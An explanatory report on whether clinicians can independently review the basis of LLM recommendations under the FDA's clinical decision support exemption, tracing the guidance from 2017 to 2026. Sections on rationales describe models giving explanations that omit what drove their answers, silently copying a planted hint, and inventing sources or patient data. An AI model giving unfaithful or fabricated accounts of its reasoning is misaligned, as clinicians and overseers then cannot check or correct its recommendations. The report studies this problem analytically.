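# Whether clinicians can independently review the basis of LLM recommendations

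## What does the exemption say, and what does it assume about clinicians?

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives clinicians information or recommendations about preventing, diagnosing or treating a patient's disease. In the United States, such software normally counts as a medical device and is regulated by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since December 2016, however, federal law has excluded some CDS from the definition of a device. One condition of this exemption is that the software's maker intends clinicians to be able to review the basis of its recommendations for themselves, so that they do not rely mainly on the software. Some CDS now runs on large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks trained on text that write answers by predicting one piece of text after another. An LLM can give fluent reasons for any treatment it suggests, but a clinician who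 reads those reasons may not have reviewed the basis of the suggestion.

In a typical case, a physician might see a 74-year-old patient whose heart monitor report gives a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. She enters the diagnosis, the patient's age, kidney results and current medicines into an LLM tool. The tool returns a short list of treatments with one anticoagulant (a drug that prevents blood clots) at the top, followed by a well-written paragraph about stroke risk, kidney function and a clinical guideline. She has a few minutes left in the appointment to prescribe the drug, choose another or look further.

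That paragraph is a rationale, the reasons an LLM writes in support of its answer, including any step-by-step reasoning (chain of thought). A rationale is faithful if it reflects what determined the answer and plausible if it sounds right. Suppose the model put that drug first because an old referral letter in the chart named it. The paragraph about stroke risk would then be plausible, and perhaps good medicine, but not faithful. The guideline citation may come from retrieval-augmented generation, in which the model receives retrieved documents and cites them in its answer. The physician can open and read those documents, but the model still writes the sentences that connect them to her patient.

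### Why software for diagnosis or treatment is a device

Section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines medical devices by their purpose, covering products "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease" or in its cure, mitigation, treatment or prevention. Thorogood, Touré and colleagues (2018), in *Genetic database software as medical devices*, explain that the FDA infers a maker's intent from labels, advertising and other statements, and from the circumstances in which the product is sold and used. Regulators at first worried mostly about software inside machines that could injure people directly, such as the Therac-25, a radiation machine whose defective software caused several fatal overdoses. They later also worried about stand-alone software, which harms patients through the decisions people make with it.

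If a product is a device, its maker has duties before and after sale. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Health Care* (2024), most AI devices are in the moderate-risk class, and their makers generally file a premarket notification, or 510(k). The FDA then has to find the product "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on the market. If no such device exists, the maker can file a De Novo request, and some high-risk products need full premarket approval. All device makers must also report adverse events, register their establishments, list their devices and follow quality-system rules. By its own count, the FDA had authorized about 950 AI devices by August 2024, most of them in radiology.

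CDS that meets every condition of the exemption is non-device CDS, and its maker owes none of these device duties. The FDA does not examine the software's accuracy before sale. Congress relied on the clinician to provide the protection that device review would otherwise give the patient.

### The four criteria

The exemption grew out of a dispute over stand-alone software. In 2013 the FDA and its counterparts abroad defined "software as a medical device", which needs no hardware of its own. Evans and Ossorio (2018), in *The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software After 21st Century Cures*, recount that the software industry feared a broad regulatory program and pressed Congress for clarification. Congress responded with section 3060 of the 21st Century Cures Act, which became law on December 13, 2016. It removed five kinds of software from the device definition: administrative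 systems, wellness software, electronic patient records, software that moves or displays test data, and some clinical decision support (CDS) software. For several of these, the act only made the FDA's existing restraint mandatory, but the treatment of CDS had been less settled.

The idea of relying on the clinician predates the act. Thorogood and colleagues quote earlier FDA guidance that allowed for expert systems intended to involve "competent human intervention before any impact on human health occurs".

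The CDS provision is section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which the U.S. Code carries as one long sentence. The FDA divides it into four criteria, and software must meet all of them:

1. It is not meant to acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a system such as a heart monitor.
2. It is meant to display, analyze or print medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind, such as clinical studies and practice guidelines.
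3. It is meant to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It is meant to enable that professional "to independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that the maker does not intend the professional to "rely primarily" on them in deciding about an individual patient.

The atrial fibrillation tool shows how the criteria work together. It reads the text of a report, not the heart tracing, so it meets Criterion 1; software that analyzed the tracing would be a device. Its inputs are chart data and guidelines, and its user is a physician. If the patient used the same tool at home, the exemption would not apply. For a text-based LLM tool used by a clinician, the exemption therefore depends largely on Criterion 4.

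Congress also let the FDA bring exempt software back under device regulation. The agency must find that use of the software "would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences", publish a proposed order with its evidence, take public comments for at least 30 days and issue a final order. The factors it must consider in making the finding include whether a clinician has a "reasonable opportunity" to review the basis of the recommendation, which depends on the actual conditions of use.

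Criterion 4 depends on the maker's intent. Evans and Ossorio stress that the software need not succeed in explaining itself to physicians, because the maker "merely needs to intend" that it do so. A company could design and label its product for careful review, sell it to clinics where nobody reviews the recommendations, and still have a fair claim to the exemption, at least until the pattern of use became evidence of a different intent. Conversely, a tool whose maker hid the inputs does not qualify, even if a physician checks every answer against a textbook.

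There is a practical case for writing the test this way, since device law is based on intended use, and a regulator can read a product's labels and inspect its screens but cannot watch every consultation. But Evans and Ossorio doubted that the FDA could tell whether software explains its recommendations in terms a physician can critique, or whether its maker intended it to.

### The premise behind Criterion 4

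Congress did not explain in the provision how review protects patients. Evans and Ossorio read it as implying that lawmakers had determined that a physician's power to override an algorithm adds a significant layer of safety. For that layer to work, the software must first show the basis of its recommendation. The clinician must then be able to understand that basis, have time to weigh it against what she knows about the patient, and finally use her own judgment to decide, which sometimes means rejecting the recommendation.

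The safeguard fails if any one of the four steps fails. Say the tool has ranked the wrong anticoagulant first because it used an outdated kidney result. The physician will miss the error if the tool does not show which result it used, if she sees the result but does not know why it matters for this drug, or if she skims because the next patient is waiting. She may also see everything, understand it, have the time, and still go along with the list. If each step held nine times in ten, independently of the others, all four would hold only about two times in three.

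Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on an automated system's suggestions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022) distinguishes errors of commission, in which the user follows incorrect advice, from errors of omission, in which the user fails to act because the system didn't prompt them to. A physician who prescribes the wrong drug because the tool listed it first makes an error of commission. If the physician misses a dangerous interaction that the tool never flagged, that is an error of omission, and reading the tool's reasons doesn't protect against it unless the physician thinks to ask what those reasons leave out.

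Overriding the software does not always help the patient. Evans and Ossorio point out that a physician may override software that was correctly applying established knowledge, in a health system where physicians widely disregard drug-label warnings. She may also know something the software's designers never thought to include. The exemption assumes that cases where the physician knows more matter more than mistaken overrides, or at least matter often enough to make independent judgment worth protecting.

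### How the FDA read Criterion 4 from 2017 to 2022

FDA guidance does not bind the agency or the public, but developers plan around it. The FDA issued three versions of its guidance on clinical decision support (CDS) before 2026.

The first was the FDA's draft *Clinical and Patient Decision Support Software* (2017), which asked developers to explain the software's purpose, its intended user, its inputs and the rationale for each recommendation. It also stated that the user "should be able to reach the same recommendation on his or her own". The sources had to be public, such as published guidelines, and easy for the user to find and understand. Software that suggests liver tests before a patient starts a statin was exempt, since any physician can look up the advice. Software that picks a class of blood pressure drug with an algorithm not disclosed to the user remained a device.

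Under that draft, the exemption depended almost entirely on whether the clinician could see and understand the basis for a recommendation. The physician with the atrial fibrillation patient would have to be able to reach the same drug choice from the chart and the public guideline, without the tool. If she could, the tool might offer her little beyond speed and reminders of things she had forgotten.

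The second draft, of September 2019, dropped that test and the demand for public sources. The FDA now wanted a plain-language description of the algorithm's logic and of the data behind it, "regardless of the complexity of the software and whether or not it is proprietary". Sources only had to be available to the user and could include information from the developer. Lenz (2019), in *FDA Issues a Second Draft Guidance for Clinical Decision Support Software*, read this to mean that even complex software, including machine learning, could qualify if the clinician could confirm the output independently from the same inputs and basis. But if a recommendation rested on information the clinician could not be expected to understand, the FDA still considered the clinician to be relying primarily on the software.

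The 2019 draft also considered risk when clinicians could not review the basis for a recommendation. In those cases, the FDA planned to focus its oversight on software for serious or critical conditions. For non-serious conditions, it planned to use enforcement discretion, meaning it would not enforce device requirements even though the software legally remained a device. The final guidance, issued in September 2022, dropped this distinction.

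In the 2022 version the FDA turned Criterion 4 into four recommendations:

- The software or its labeling should state the purpose, the intended user and the patient population.
- It should identify the required inputs, how to obtain them and what quality they need.
- It should describe in plain language how the developer built and validated the algorithm, with the logic or method, the data and the results of clinical studies.
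- The output for each patient should include relevant information about that patient and flag what is unknown, such as missing or corrupted data.

The FDA's worked example was a tool that lists treatments for end-stage kidney disease. The tool names the guidelines it implements, explains how the patient's data match their criteria, and reports any expected input missing from the record. A rule-based program can do this because it produces its output by matching the patient's data to the criteria. An LLM tool can also supply a general description of its method, and the FDA listed "AI/ML techniques" among the methods a developer might summarize. It is harder for an LLM tool to explain how its logic applied to a particular patient. The model's written rationale is the obvious candidate for that explanation, but the FDA's 2022 recommendations do not include showing that such a rationale is faithful.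 The closest the FDA came to asking for evidence was a remark that some developers may need usability testing to find out whether their design meets Criterion 4.

In 2022, the FDA also added time pressure and automation bias to the guidance. It excluded software for critical, time-sensitive decisions because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. It also reasoned that people accept a single answer more readily than a list, so it held that software giving one specific treatment directive fails Criterion 3. A tool that ranked several treatments for atrial fibrillation could pass, but not if it named only its first choice. Al-Faruque (2022) reported in *Legal expert* that critics thought the guidance contradicted the Cures Act. The law firm Cooley noted in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* that the FDA cited only a 2004 article from an aeronautics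 institute to support its concern about automation bias, and that the January 2026 revision, which relaxed the rule on single recommendations, still cites only that article.

### Early doubts about inscrutable software

Legal scholars saw a problem with Criterion 4 well before LLM tools reached clinics. In 2018, Thorogood and colleagues cited Senger and O'Leary's view that complex and inscrutable algorithms were already "eroding" the exception because reviewers cannot meaningfully second-guess the results.

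Evans and Ossorio argued that the difficulty depends on where the software's knowledge comes from. Some CDS applies existing knowledge, such as a drug label's warning about an interaction, which a physician can look up. Other CDS infers new knowledge from data, as when software mines the records of a hospital's past intensive-care patients to predict whether admission will help a new one. No guideline contains that prediction, so the physician has nothing independent to compare it with. Yet they thought such software, if well validated, might make better decisions than established knowledge would, since drug trials may not reflect real patients and commercial interests sometimes drive guidelines. A rule that favors reviewable software can therefore favor the less accurate tool.

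They also worried that developers would game the condition, for example with labels that require physician supervision. Such a label would keep the product outside FDA review and shift responsibility for its errors to the physician.

The software in their example makes predictions from patterns in data, and a physician who gets a prediction without an explanation at least knows that she has not seen its basis. An LLM can give medical reasons for its recommendation. If those reasons are faithful, they may fix the problem these critics described, but if they are only plausible, the physician loses the warning that a missing explanation gave her.

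## What does the FDA expect software to show a clinician?

On January 6, 2026, the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance. It reissued the new version on January 29 to remove leftover references to time-critical decisions from its discussion of Criterion 3. The FDA makes four recommendations for Criterion 4 and applies them to five hypothetical programs. As with all FDA guidance, developers may take another approach, as long as clinicians can still independently review the basis of the software's recommendations. Developers generally judge for themselves whether their products meet the criteria, but they can ask the FDA for a determination if they are unsure.

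### The four recommendations

The FDA kept its four headings from 2022 but changed some of the wording beneath them. The headings cover the software's purpose and users, its inputs, its algorithm and the individual patient. For the atrial fibrillation tool, the inputs would include the kidney test result, and a careful developer would state how recent that result must be.

The plain-language description of the algorithm should let a clinician judge whether the patients in the data resemble her own, whether the developer tested the algorithm on separate cases, and for which groups of patients it is untested or performs unevenly.

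The output should show the individual patient's relevant data and flag any gaps, as in the 2022 guidance. The FDA adds that clinicians will understand a recommendation better if they can see "how the logic was applied for the patient", for example which of the patient's data met which guideline criterion.

A developer can satisfy the first three recommendations with a single label that is the same for every patient. Only the fourth requires something new for each patient, and it is the most likely of the four to expose a particular mistake, such as the outdated kidney result that put the wrong anticoagulant first.

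Clinicians should also be able to access the sources behind a recommendation. These can be guidelines with their dates, published studies or information from the developer. For drug interactions, the FDA suggests a direct link to a current source such as DailyMed, the federal database of drug labels. The recommendation should be based on information whose meaning the clinician can understand independently, and on inputs that leave out nothing material.

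The FDA's wording changed most in how it asks developers to describe the algorithm. In 2022 it asked for a summary of the "logic or methods". It now asks for the "general approach", in as much detail as suits the user, and mentions logic and methods only as things the summary could include. It also advises developers to avoid information overload by presenting the information most important to the decision first and keeping the rest available. *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*, a commentary from Medmarc, which insures device makers, suggests that the change most helps developers of machine-learning tools, who had the most trouble explaining their algorithm's logic. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, by the lawyers Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), calls it a welcome change for companies with complex or proprietary algorithms.

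In 2026, the FDA also added the condition that the description be "sufficient" for the user to understand the basis of the recommendation. A general description may be nearly sufficient for a program that matches patients to a guideline, because the guideline supplies the remaining detail. But if a program learned its own patterns from data, a summary of its general approach doesn't explain any particular recommendation.

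### Programs that pass and programs that fail

Three of the FDA's five example programs satisfy Criterion 4, and the other two fail only that criterion. None is for urgent decisions, and in every case the FDA assumes that the clinician has enough time and training to assess the material. The examples therefore address only what the software discloses, not whether real clinicians have that time and training.

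One program that passes is the kidney disease example that the FDA already used in 2022. The most important thing it shows is the output for each patient, which compares the patient's data with the guideline's criteria for each treatment. If the program has misread a lab value, a nephrologist can see the value next to the criterion and catch the error. Without that output, the nephrologist would have only a list of treatments and the guideline, and would have to check the patient's data against the criteria alone.

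Two more programs rank treatments by analyzing outcomes in a database of clinical studies, using the patient's diagnosis and demographics. The program for chemotherapy drugs passes, but the one for depression treatments fails.

| What the clinician gets | Chemotherapy (passes) | Depression (fails) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The patient data the program used | Yes | Yes |
| Full reports of the studies | Yes | No |
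| The studies that best match this patient | Yes | No |
| Warnings and contraindications from the drug labels | Yes | No |

The chemotherapy program also shows how its developer selected the studies, how strong each one is and what the ranking is based on. An oncologist who doubts the first drug on the list can open the closest study and see how many patients it had and whether it was randomized. A psychiatrist using the depression program is told that the ranking came from clinical studies and which facts about the patient were used, but cannot find out which studies led to one treatment being ranked above another. The FDA rejects the depression program for its gaps "taken together", so it is unclear whether a single gap, such as the missing reports, would have been enough to reject it.

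The other failing program suggests follow-up options after a patient's annual mammogram, using her medical record and the latest mammogram report. It is the only one of the five that the FDA describes as trained on data, with 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. Its label covers the purpose, the users, the patients and the outputs, and the developer reports summary performance. The FDA finds three things missing:

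- The clinician can't tell which information from the record or the report the program considered.
- She knows that the training set was large, but has no details on whether the developer validated the program on independent cases, or on how the cases were spread across sites, breast densities and ethnic groups. She therefore can't judge whether the results apply to her patients.
- She has nothing that would help her understand "the key variables that influenced the recommendations".

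A better label would fill the second gap and perhaps the first. Filling the third requires an explanation of this recommendation for this patient, which is the hardest to supply. None of the four recommendations uses the phrase "key variables"; the closest they come is the remark about how the logic applied to the patient. Read literally, the phrase also refers to the variables that caused the program's output. A list of factors that any radiologist would think relevant, such as age, breast density and family history, would not be enough unless those factors had actually affected the output. The FDA does not explain how a developer should determine which variables affected it, or how anyone else could check.

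The remaining program that passes avoids this difficulty because it is simple. It suggests follow-up for patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease based on two inputs, age and average steps walked per day. The clinician sees the patient's average beside that of similar people in the developer's database, along with a note of days with missing or erratic data. Because there are only two inputs, she can easily tell what drove the recommendation, whereas a program that reads a whole chart might have used any of hundreds of facts.

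### Urgent decisions

Software for a critical, time-sensitive decision still fails Criterion 4, no matter how much it discloses. In 2022, the FDA discussed time pressure and automation bias mainly under Criterion 3, as signs that software directs a clinician's judgment instead of supporting it. The 2026 version puts both under Criterion 4, so the FDA now considers the level of automation and the urgency of the decision when it assesses whether a clinician can review the basis for a recommendation.

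The move answered critics who, according to the law firm Covington, had objected that urgency was not part of the statutory criteria and did not belong in Criterion 3. Gonzalez and Newberger see no practical effect, because software for urgent decisions was a device before the move and still is.

In the FDA's examples, a program that scans patient information for signs of stroke or sepsis and raises an alarm is a device. So is one that uses a radiologist's written findings to decide whether a stroke patient should go to a major center, even though it doesn't analyze the scan itself. In other examples, the FDA's treatment depends on the time frame. Software that sorts patients with chronic low back pain into a care pathway can avoid device enforcement, but not software that does the same for acute back pain after an injury. The FDA is also lenient toward a program that estimates the risk of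 a future cardiovascular event, but not one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

Agency staff discussed the last example at a town hall for industry on March 11, 2026, transcribed in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026). Aneesh Deoras, an acting division director, explained that the 24-hour prediction fails because the clinician lacks time to consider its basis. He added that software concerned with harm in the next 24 hours does not always fail, that use in acute or intensive care is not decisive, and that even an alert can be exempt if the clinician has time to consider its basis. Developers therefore have to judge case by case, and Covington notes that the FDA has still not defined when a decision counts as time-critical.

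The rule depends on the decision the software is for, regardless of the clinic's schedule. The physician choosing an anticoagulant in the last minutes of an appointment is probably not making a time-critical decision in the FDA's sense, since the choice could wait while she read more. But she may have no more time to review the tool's reasons than a colleague in an emergency department.

### When the software gives only one answer

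Software that names a single treatment or calculates a risk score for a specific disease still formally fails Criterion 3. But the FDA now intends to use enforcement discretion when "only one option is clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria. Its examples include one program that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, another that drafts a treatment plan for cognitive impairment, and a third that estimates the risk of death in the first year after a lung transplant.

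The discretion has limits. The FDA would still regulate the antibiotic program if it also analyzed spectroscopy data, and the cardiovascular risk score if it used genetic variants without established relevance. It would also regulate a program that drafts a radiology summary with a specific diagnosis if the program drew on information that nobody could trace to "well-understood and accepted sources". A program must also satisfy Criterion 4.

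Gonzalez and Newberger wondered why the FDA didn't read Criterion 3 more broadly, since the result for developers is the same. One difference is that the agency can withdraw its discretion, whereas it can regulate non-device CDS as a device only through the formal process that Congress prescribed.

Covington notes that the FDA's policy does not explain how a developer should determine that only one option is clinically appropriate. In one example the program itself seems to decide this, offering a single diagnosis if the alternatives are "highly improbable" and several if they are not. If the program wrongly dismisses the alternatives, the clinician sees only the wrong diagnosis, without a list that might have prompted her to consider another.

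In 2026 the FDA deleted its earlier warning about software that gives a single answer. It kept the definition of automation bias and the statement that the level of automation matters, but it no longer explains what makes software more or less automated. When software gives only one answer, the clinician's review of its basis matters more, and several of the new examples include a reminder that a clinician should review, revise and finalize the output.

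### What the FDA has said about AI

Commissioner Marty Makary presented the January guidance as a way to cut regulation and promote innovation in AI. The main text names AI only in the phrase "AI/ML techniques", which the FDA kept from the 2022 version as one possible approach. Covington overlooked that phrase and wrote that the guidance does not mention AI, as did Gonzalez and Newberger. None of the examples involves a generative model. The mammogram program comes closest, since it learned from cases, but it outputs a list of options without reasons. The FDA has not shown how it would treat a program that writes its own fluent explanation.

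When the moderator of the March town hall asked about LLMs, Deoras answered that LLM software "may meet this criterion [Criterion 4] if it can sufficiently enable" a clinician to review the basis independently, and referred developers to the recommendations in the guidance. LLM tools are therefore not excluded, and they face no additional test. Deoras also said that the FDA has no specific recommendations on what kind of usability evidence would show that clinicians can review the basis of a program's recommendations, though it may ask for such evidence if it doubts that a program meets Criterion 4.

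In August the FDA (2026) asked for comments by October 19 on a discussion paper about medical devices that use generative AI. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, stresses that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. It contains 26 questions on subjects such as risk assessment, testing before sale and monitoring afterwards. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes some overlap with the CDS guidance. One topic is whether AI agents that act in several steps, with fewer chances for human review, need more oversight. The discussion paper covers software that already counts as a device, so it does not settle which LLM tools are exempt.

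### Criticism from both sides

Industry's main complaint about the 2022 version was that the FDA had added conditions Congress never wrote. On February 6, 2023, the Clinical Decision Support Coalition, an industry group, petitioned the agency to withdraw it. According to RAPS's *Industry group petitions FDA to withdraw CDS guidance*, the group argued that the guidance violated the Cures Act and tried to regulate clinical practice, which is outside the FDA's authority. MedTech Dive reported that the coalition wanted software to be able to recommend a single diagnosis or treatment, and did not want urgency alone to make software a device. Some developers, including the sepsis detection software maker Bayesian Health, found the 2022 text clear and helpful.

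Barbara Evans, the law professor who wrote with Ossorio in 2018, filed a second petition. BioWorld's *FDA's guidance for clinical decision support draws second request for withdrawal* reports her argument that the guidance disregarded the First Amendment. Senator Bill Cassidy, who later chaired the Senate's health committee, also objected in April 2024 that the FDA had departed from the terms of the Cures Act.

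Gonzalez and Newberger also criticized the 2022 version, writing that its disclosure requirements seemed "virtually impossible to meet". Developers did not know how to give a clinician enough detail to confirm an output without revealing proprietary information.

In its 2026 revision, the FDA gave the coalition much of what it wanted on single recommendations, though by enforcement discretion, and almost nothing on urgent decisions. The FDA did not ask for public comment first, which Gonzalez and Newberger found unusual for changes of this size. They also asked whether the agency had "to some extent, prioritized innovation over patient safety". They were concerned about software that gives clinicians risk scores or likely diagnoses without proper validation.

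Goodman and Morgan (2026), of the University of Maryland School of Medicine, warned in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research* that many generative tools that would probably have needed FDA sign-off under the old policy could now reach clinics without it. They gave the example of AI scribes, which take notes during a consultation and may soon suggest diagnoses from a conversation that the clinician does not closely remember. They also thought that explainable and traceable outputs were not enough. Researchers would have to find out how much information to give clinicians, when and in what form, since too little can hide a problem and too much can bury it or lead to unnecessary tests. The FDA also advises against information overload, but offers no evidence on how much information is right.

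Observers disagree about how much the FDA's position changed. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, wrote that the agency had "significantly relaxed" its oversight. Covington saw no fundamental shift, because most of the existing policies survived. Covington is more accurate on Criterion 4, where the FDA's own staff said that the recommendations "have not fundamentally changed". A generative tool that gave physicians a ranked list could already have sought exemption in 2022 on much the same terms. The larger change is for tools that give a single answer or a risk score, and Goodman and Morgan have good reason to expect more software of this kind without FDA review.

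Both versions are weak on validation. The FDA recommends that developers describe their clinical studies to the user, but it does not check those descriptions before exempt software goes on sale. In the lung disease example, it asks only for "any validation studies, as appropriate". A clinician who receives a summary of good results has to trust the developer or find time to read the studies herself.

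## What counts as the basis of a language model's recommendation?

Congress did not define "basis", which appears in Criterion 4 and among the factors the FDA must weigh before it brings exempt software back under device regulation. In ordinary usage, the basis of a recommendation can mean what led to it or what supports it. When a program matches a patient's data to a guideline, the guideline both determines the recommendation and supports it. With an LLM, what led to the recommendation can differ from what supports it.

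### How an LLM produces an answer and its reasons

An LLM works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the atrial fibrillation example, the chart data, any retrieved documents and the physician's question all enter the network as one sequence of tokens, and the network turns each token into a list of numbers. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, describe the central operation, self-attention:

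output = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V hold each token's "query", "key" and "value", which are lists of numbers, and d is the length of a query. The network compares each token's query with the keys of all the tokens, and the softmax function converts the results into weights that add up to one. Each token's new list of numbers is the weighted sum of the values. After many layers of this and other operations, the network produces a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

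The model produces the name of the drug and every word of the rationale this way. The procedure doesn't require it to look up a guideline or apply a rule. It may have learned something equivalent to a dosing rule from its training text, or only that texts about frail, elderly patients tend to mention the lower dose, and it could write the same sentence about the rule in either case. The model predicts its answer from the preceding text, so its written reasoning can affect the answer only if it comes first.

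*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how other researchers traced the way Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, added 36 and 59. Part of the network worked like a lookup table for "something near 36 plus something near 60", and another part did addition. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the sum, it described adding the digits and carrying the one, which is a correct way to add but leaves out the lookup table.

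### Four possible meanings

The basis of a recommendation could literally mean the computation that produced it. A developer who runs the model could record the whole computation, but the record would be an enormous collection of numbers, and Atakishiyev and colleagues note that people generally cannot understand how a model predicts the next token. If Criterion 4 required clinicians to review the computation, no LLM would qualify, and neither would most other machine-learning software. The FDA does not read the criterion that way, and only its objection about "key variables" in the mammogram example comes close to being about the computation.

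Most users would probably say the basis of a recommendation is the rationale the model gives for it. A clinician can read the rationale in a minute and it concerns her own patient, but it shows her the model's logic only if it is faithful. According to Barez and colleagues, a faithful rationale must give a correct account of what caused the answer, though the account can be simplified and need not recount every internal step. The answer must depend on the stated reasons, so that altering one can alter the answer, and the reasons must include every factor that was critical to it. They add that the reasoning should be sound, though they concede that a model can reason badly and report its bad reasoning accurately.

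A physician reading a single answer can judge only whether the reasoning is sound. The other conditions concern what the model would have written if something had been different, which the answer doesn't show. She could delete the old referral letter from the input and run the tool again, but only if she already suspected the letter. Researchers often skip such checks too. Barez and colleagues used an LLM to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought. The LLM classified 14 of the 35 medical papers as relying on the written reasoning as an account of how the model worked. That share is approximate because the sample is small and the classification was automatic.

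The basis could also be the patient facts and sources that the answer cites. The physician can open the chart to see the latest kidney result and the drug label to see what it recommends at that level, so she doesn't have to trust the model's account of either. This reading therefore gives the word "independently" in Criterion 4 a clear meaning, and it is the closest to the FDA's recommendations on inputs and sources. However, the FDA refers to inputs and studies "relied upon", and the developer of an LLM tool can usually show which documents the model received but not whether a given document affected the answer.

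Lastly, the basis could be evidence that the system performs well on such patients. The physician could read a validation study to see how many cases it included, where they came from and how often the tool was right about patients over 80 with poor kidney function. The FDA asks developers to describe such studies. But Criterion 4 concerns the basis for the recommendations, and a study of the whole system is at most indirect support for any one of them. Congress also listed the likelihood and severity of harm from malfunctioning software separately from the clinician's opportunity to review the basis, which suggests that it saw reliability as a different matter. If a tool is right 95 times in 100, that is a good reason to rely on it, but Criterion 4 is for software on which clinicians do not primarily rely, and the accuracy rate doesn't help the physician tell whether a particular answer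 is wrong.

### Xu's argument that LLMs fail the test

Xu (2026), in *From "assistant" to "autonomous"*, argues that LLMs fail Criterion 4 if regulators take the criterion seriously. The article proposes a theory of legal liability and reports no experiment. Xu argues on three grounds that clinicians lack real access to the reasoning behind a recommendation.

Xu defines the basis of an LLM's recommendation as the series of probabilities from which it generates text, and no one can turn these into a chain of reasoning that a clinician could inspect. A model asked to explain itself only generates more text, which can be just as fluent and just as wrong. Older explanation methods, such as scoring how much each input contributed, would take too many resources to run on every answer in a busy hospital, and few clinicians could interpret the scores.

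Xu slightly misplaces the difficulty. The opaque part is the calculation that produces the probabilities of the possible next tokens. Software can display the probabilities themselves, and these might show that the model came close to naming another drug, but they wouldn't explain why it didn't. With that correction, Xu's point holds for every current LLM, but it rules out the exemption only if "basis" means the calculation, and the FDA has not adopted that meaning.

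Xu's next objection is to citations. A model may invent a source, or it may cite a real one that does not support the claim. Xu considers the second problem more insidious because a clinician cannot notice it without reading every source. Models can also invent patient data. In one of Xu's hypothetical cases, an LLM recommends antibiotics because a patient's lactate, a blood marker of poor oxygen supply, rose from 2.1 to 3.8 over six hours, but the record contains no such values. These errors occur in particular answers, and some tools will make fewer of them than others. They show that a clinician has to open the sources, but not whether she has time to do so.

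The remaining ground is hidden uncertainty. An LLM can give different answers to the same question, yet the screen usually presents one confident recommendation. Xu accepts that such a tool may comply with the wording of the guidance but not its purpose. The FDA asks developers to flag gaps and errors in the patient's data, but not how uncertain the software's answer is. Knowing that uncertainty would help a physician with little time decide which recommendations to check first. However, a developer can't simply display the probability of the word "apixaban", because that is not the probability that apixaban is the right drug. To estimate the probability that the drug is right, the developer would have to compare the tool's answers with known outcomes or expert judgments.

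Xu proposes requiring traceability as well as explainability. Developers would keep a tamper-evident log of the model version, the prompt, the retrieved documents, the output and the clinician's response. Such a log can show what happened but not why. In the atrial fibrillation example, it would prove that the old referral letter was in the prompt, but not that the letter caused the model to rank the drug first.

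### How clinicians judge a colleague's advice

Human advisers would also fail a test that required access to the computation. Suppose the physician phones a cardiologist, who suggests a drug and gives two reasons. She can't observe how he reached the advice, and his account of it may be incomplete, since people often settle on an answer first and look for reasons afterwards. But she can consider whether the reasons are true of her patient, relevant to the choice and sufficient to justify it. If they are, she can adopt the advice as her own judgment. An LLM's reasons might serve the same purpose, however they were produced, as long as they are sound and she can check them.

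This reply fits the purpose of Criterion 4. A physician who accepts a recommendation because she has verified good reasons for it is not relying primarily on the software, even if the software produced it in an odd way. The FDA's abandoned 2017 test, under which clinicians should be able to reach the same recommendation on their own, was based on a similar idea.

The reply also fits what clinicians do, according to *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) by Xu, Wu and colleagues (a different Xu). They worked with physicians to write nine cases from different specialties, then collected analyses of them from LLMs and from physicians of varying experience. Another 37 physicians scored and ranked the analyses. *Do I Trust the AI?* stresses that physicians consider the reasoning as well as the diagnosis. Physicians' ratings of the models rose with the models' scores on standard medical tests, but by less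 and less as the scores improved. Xu, Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that the tests miss some of what physicians value. It could also mean that physicians have trouble telling a good model from a slightly better one by reading the models' analyses. If so, their judgment of the reasons is a weak guide to how often the model is right.

An example from Barez and colleagues supports the reply in a simple case. They imagine asking a model for the perimeter of a right triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 centimetres, with a false hint in the prompt that the sum is 32. The model may copy the 32 into its last step without mentioning the hint. Its working would then be unfaithful, but any reader who adds up the sides gets 30 and catches the mistake without knowing about the hint.

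Unlike the steps of an addition, medical reasons seldom determine a single answer. Every sentence in the paragraph about stroke risk, kidney function and the guideline may be true, and together they may amply justify the recommended anticoagulant, yet they might support another drug equally well. If the referral letter decided between the two, the paragraph omits what the physician needed to review. She might know that the letter predates the patient's kidney trouble and give it no weight. A cardiologist might also leave out what swayed him, but she could ask him why he preferred that drug. She can ask the LLM too, but its reply is also generated text and may be no more faithful than the first explanation.

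The reply also fails when the clinician cannot judge the reasons. A family doctor may be able to confirm that a cited trial exists but not know whether its results apply to a patient with a rare blood disorder. If the advice came from a human specialist, she would rely on his training, licence and record. That is reasonable, but it means trusting the specialist without reviewing the basis for his advice.

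The FDA has begun to consider assessing AI devices in a similar way to doctors. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reported that the agency's August discussion paper raised a "competency-based approach" to generative AI devices. DHInsights quotes the FDA's concern that evaluation methods for software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not suit these devices, and describes the alternative as setting a baseline of competency and then monitoring outputs. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* leaves open whether the agency has the legal authority for these approaches. For now, a physician who uses an exempt LLM tool has no equivalent of a licence to rely on.

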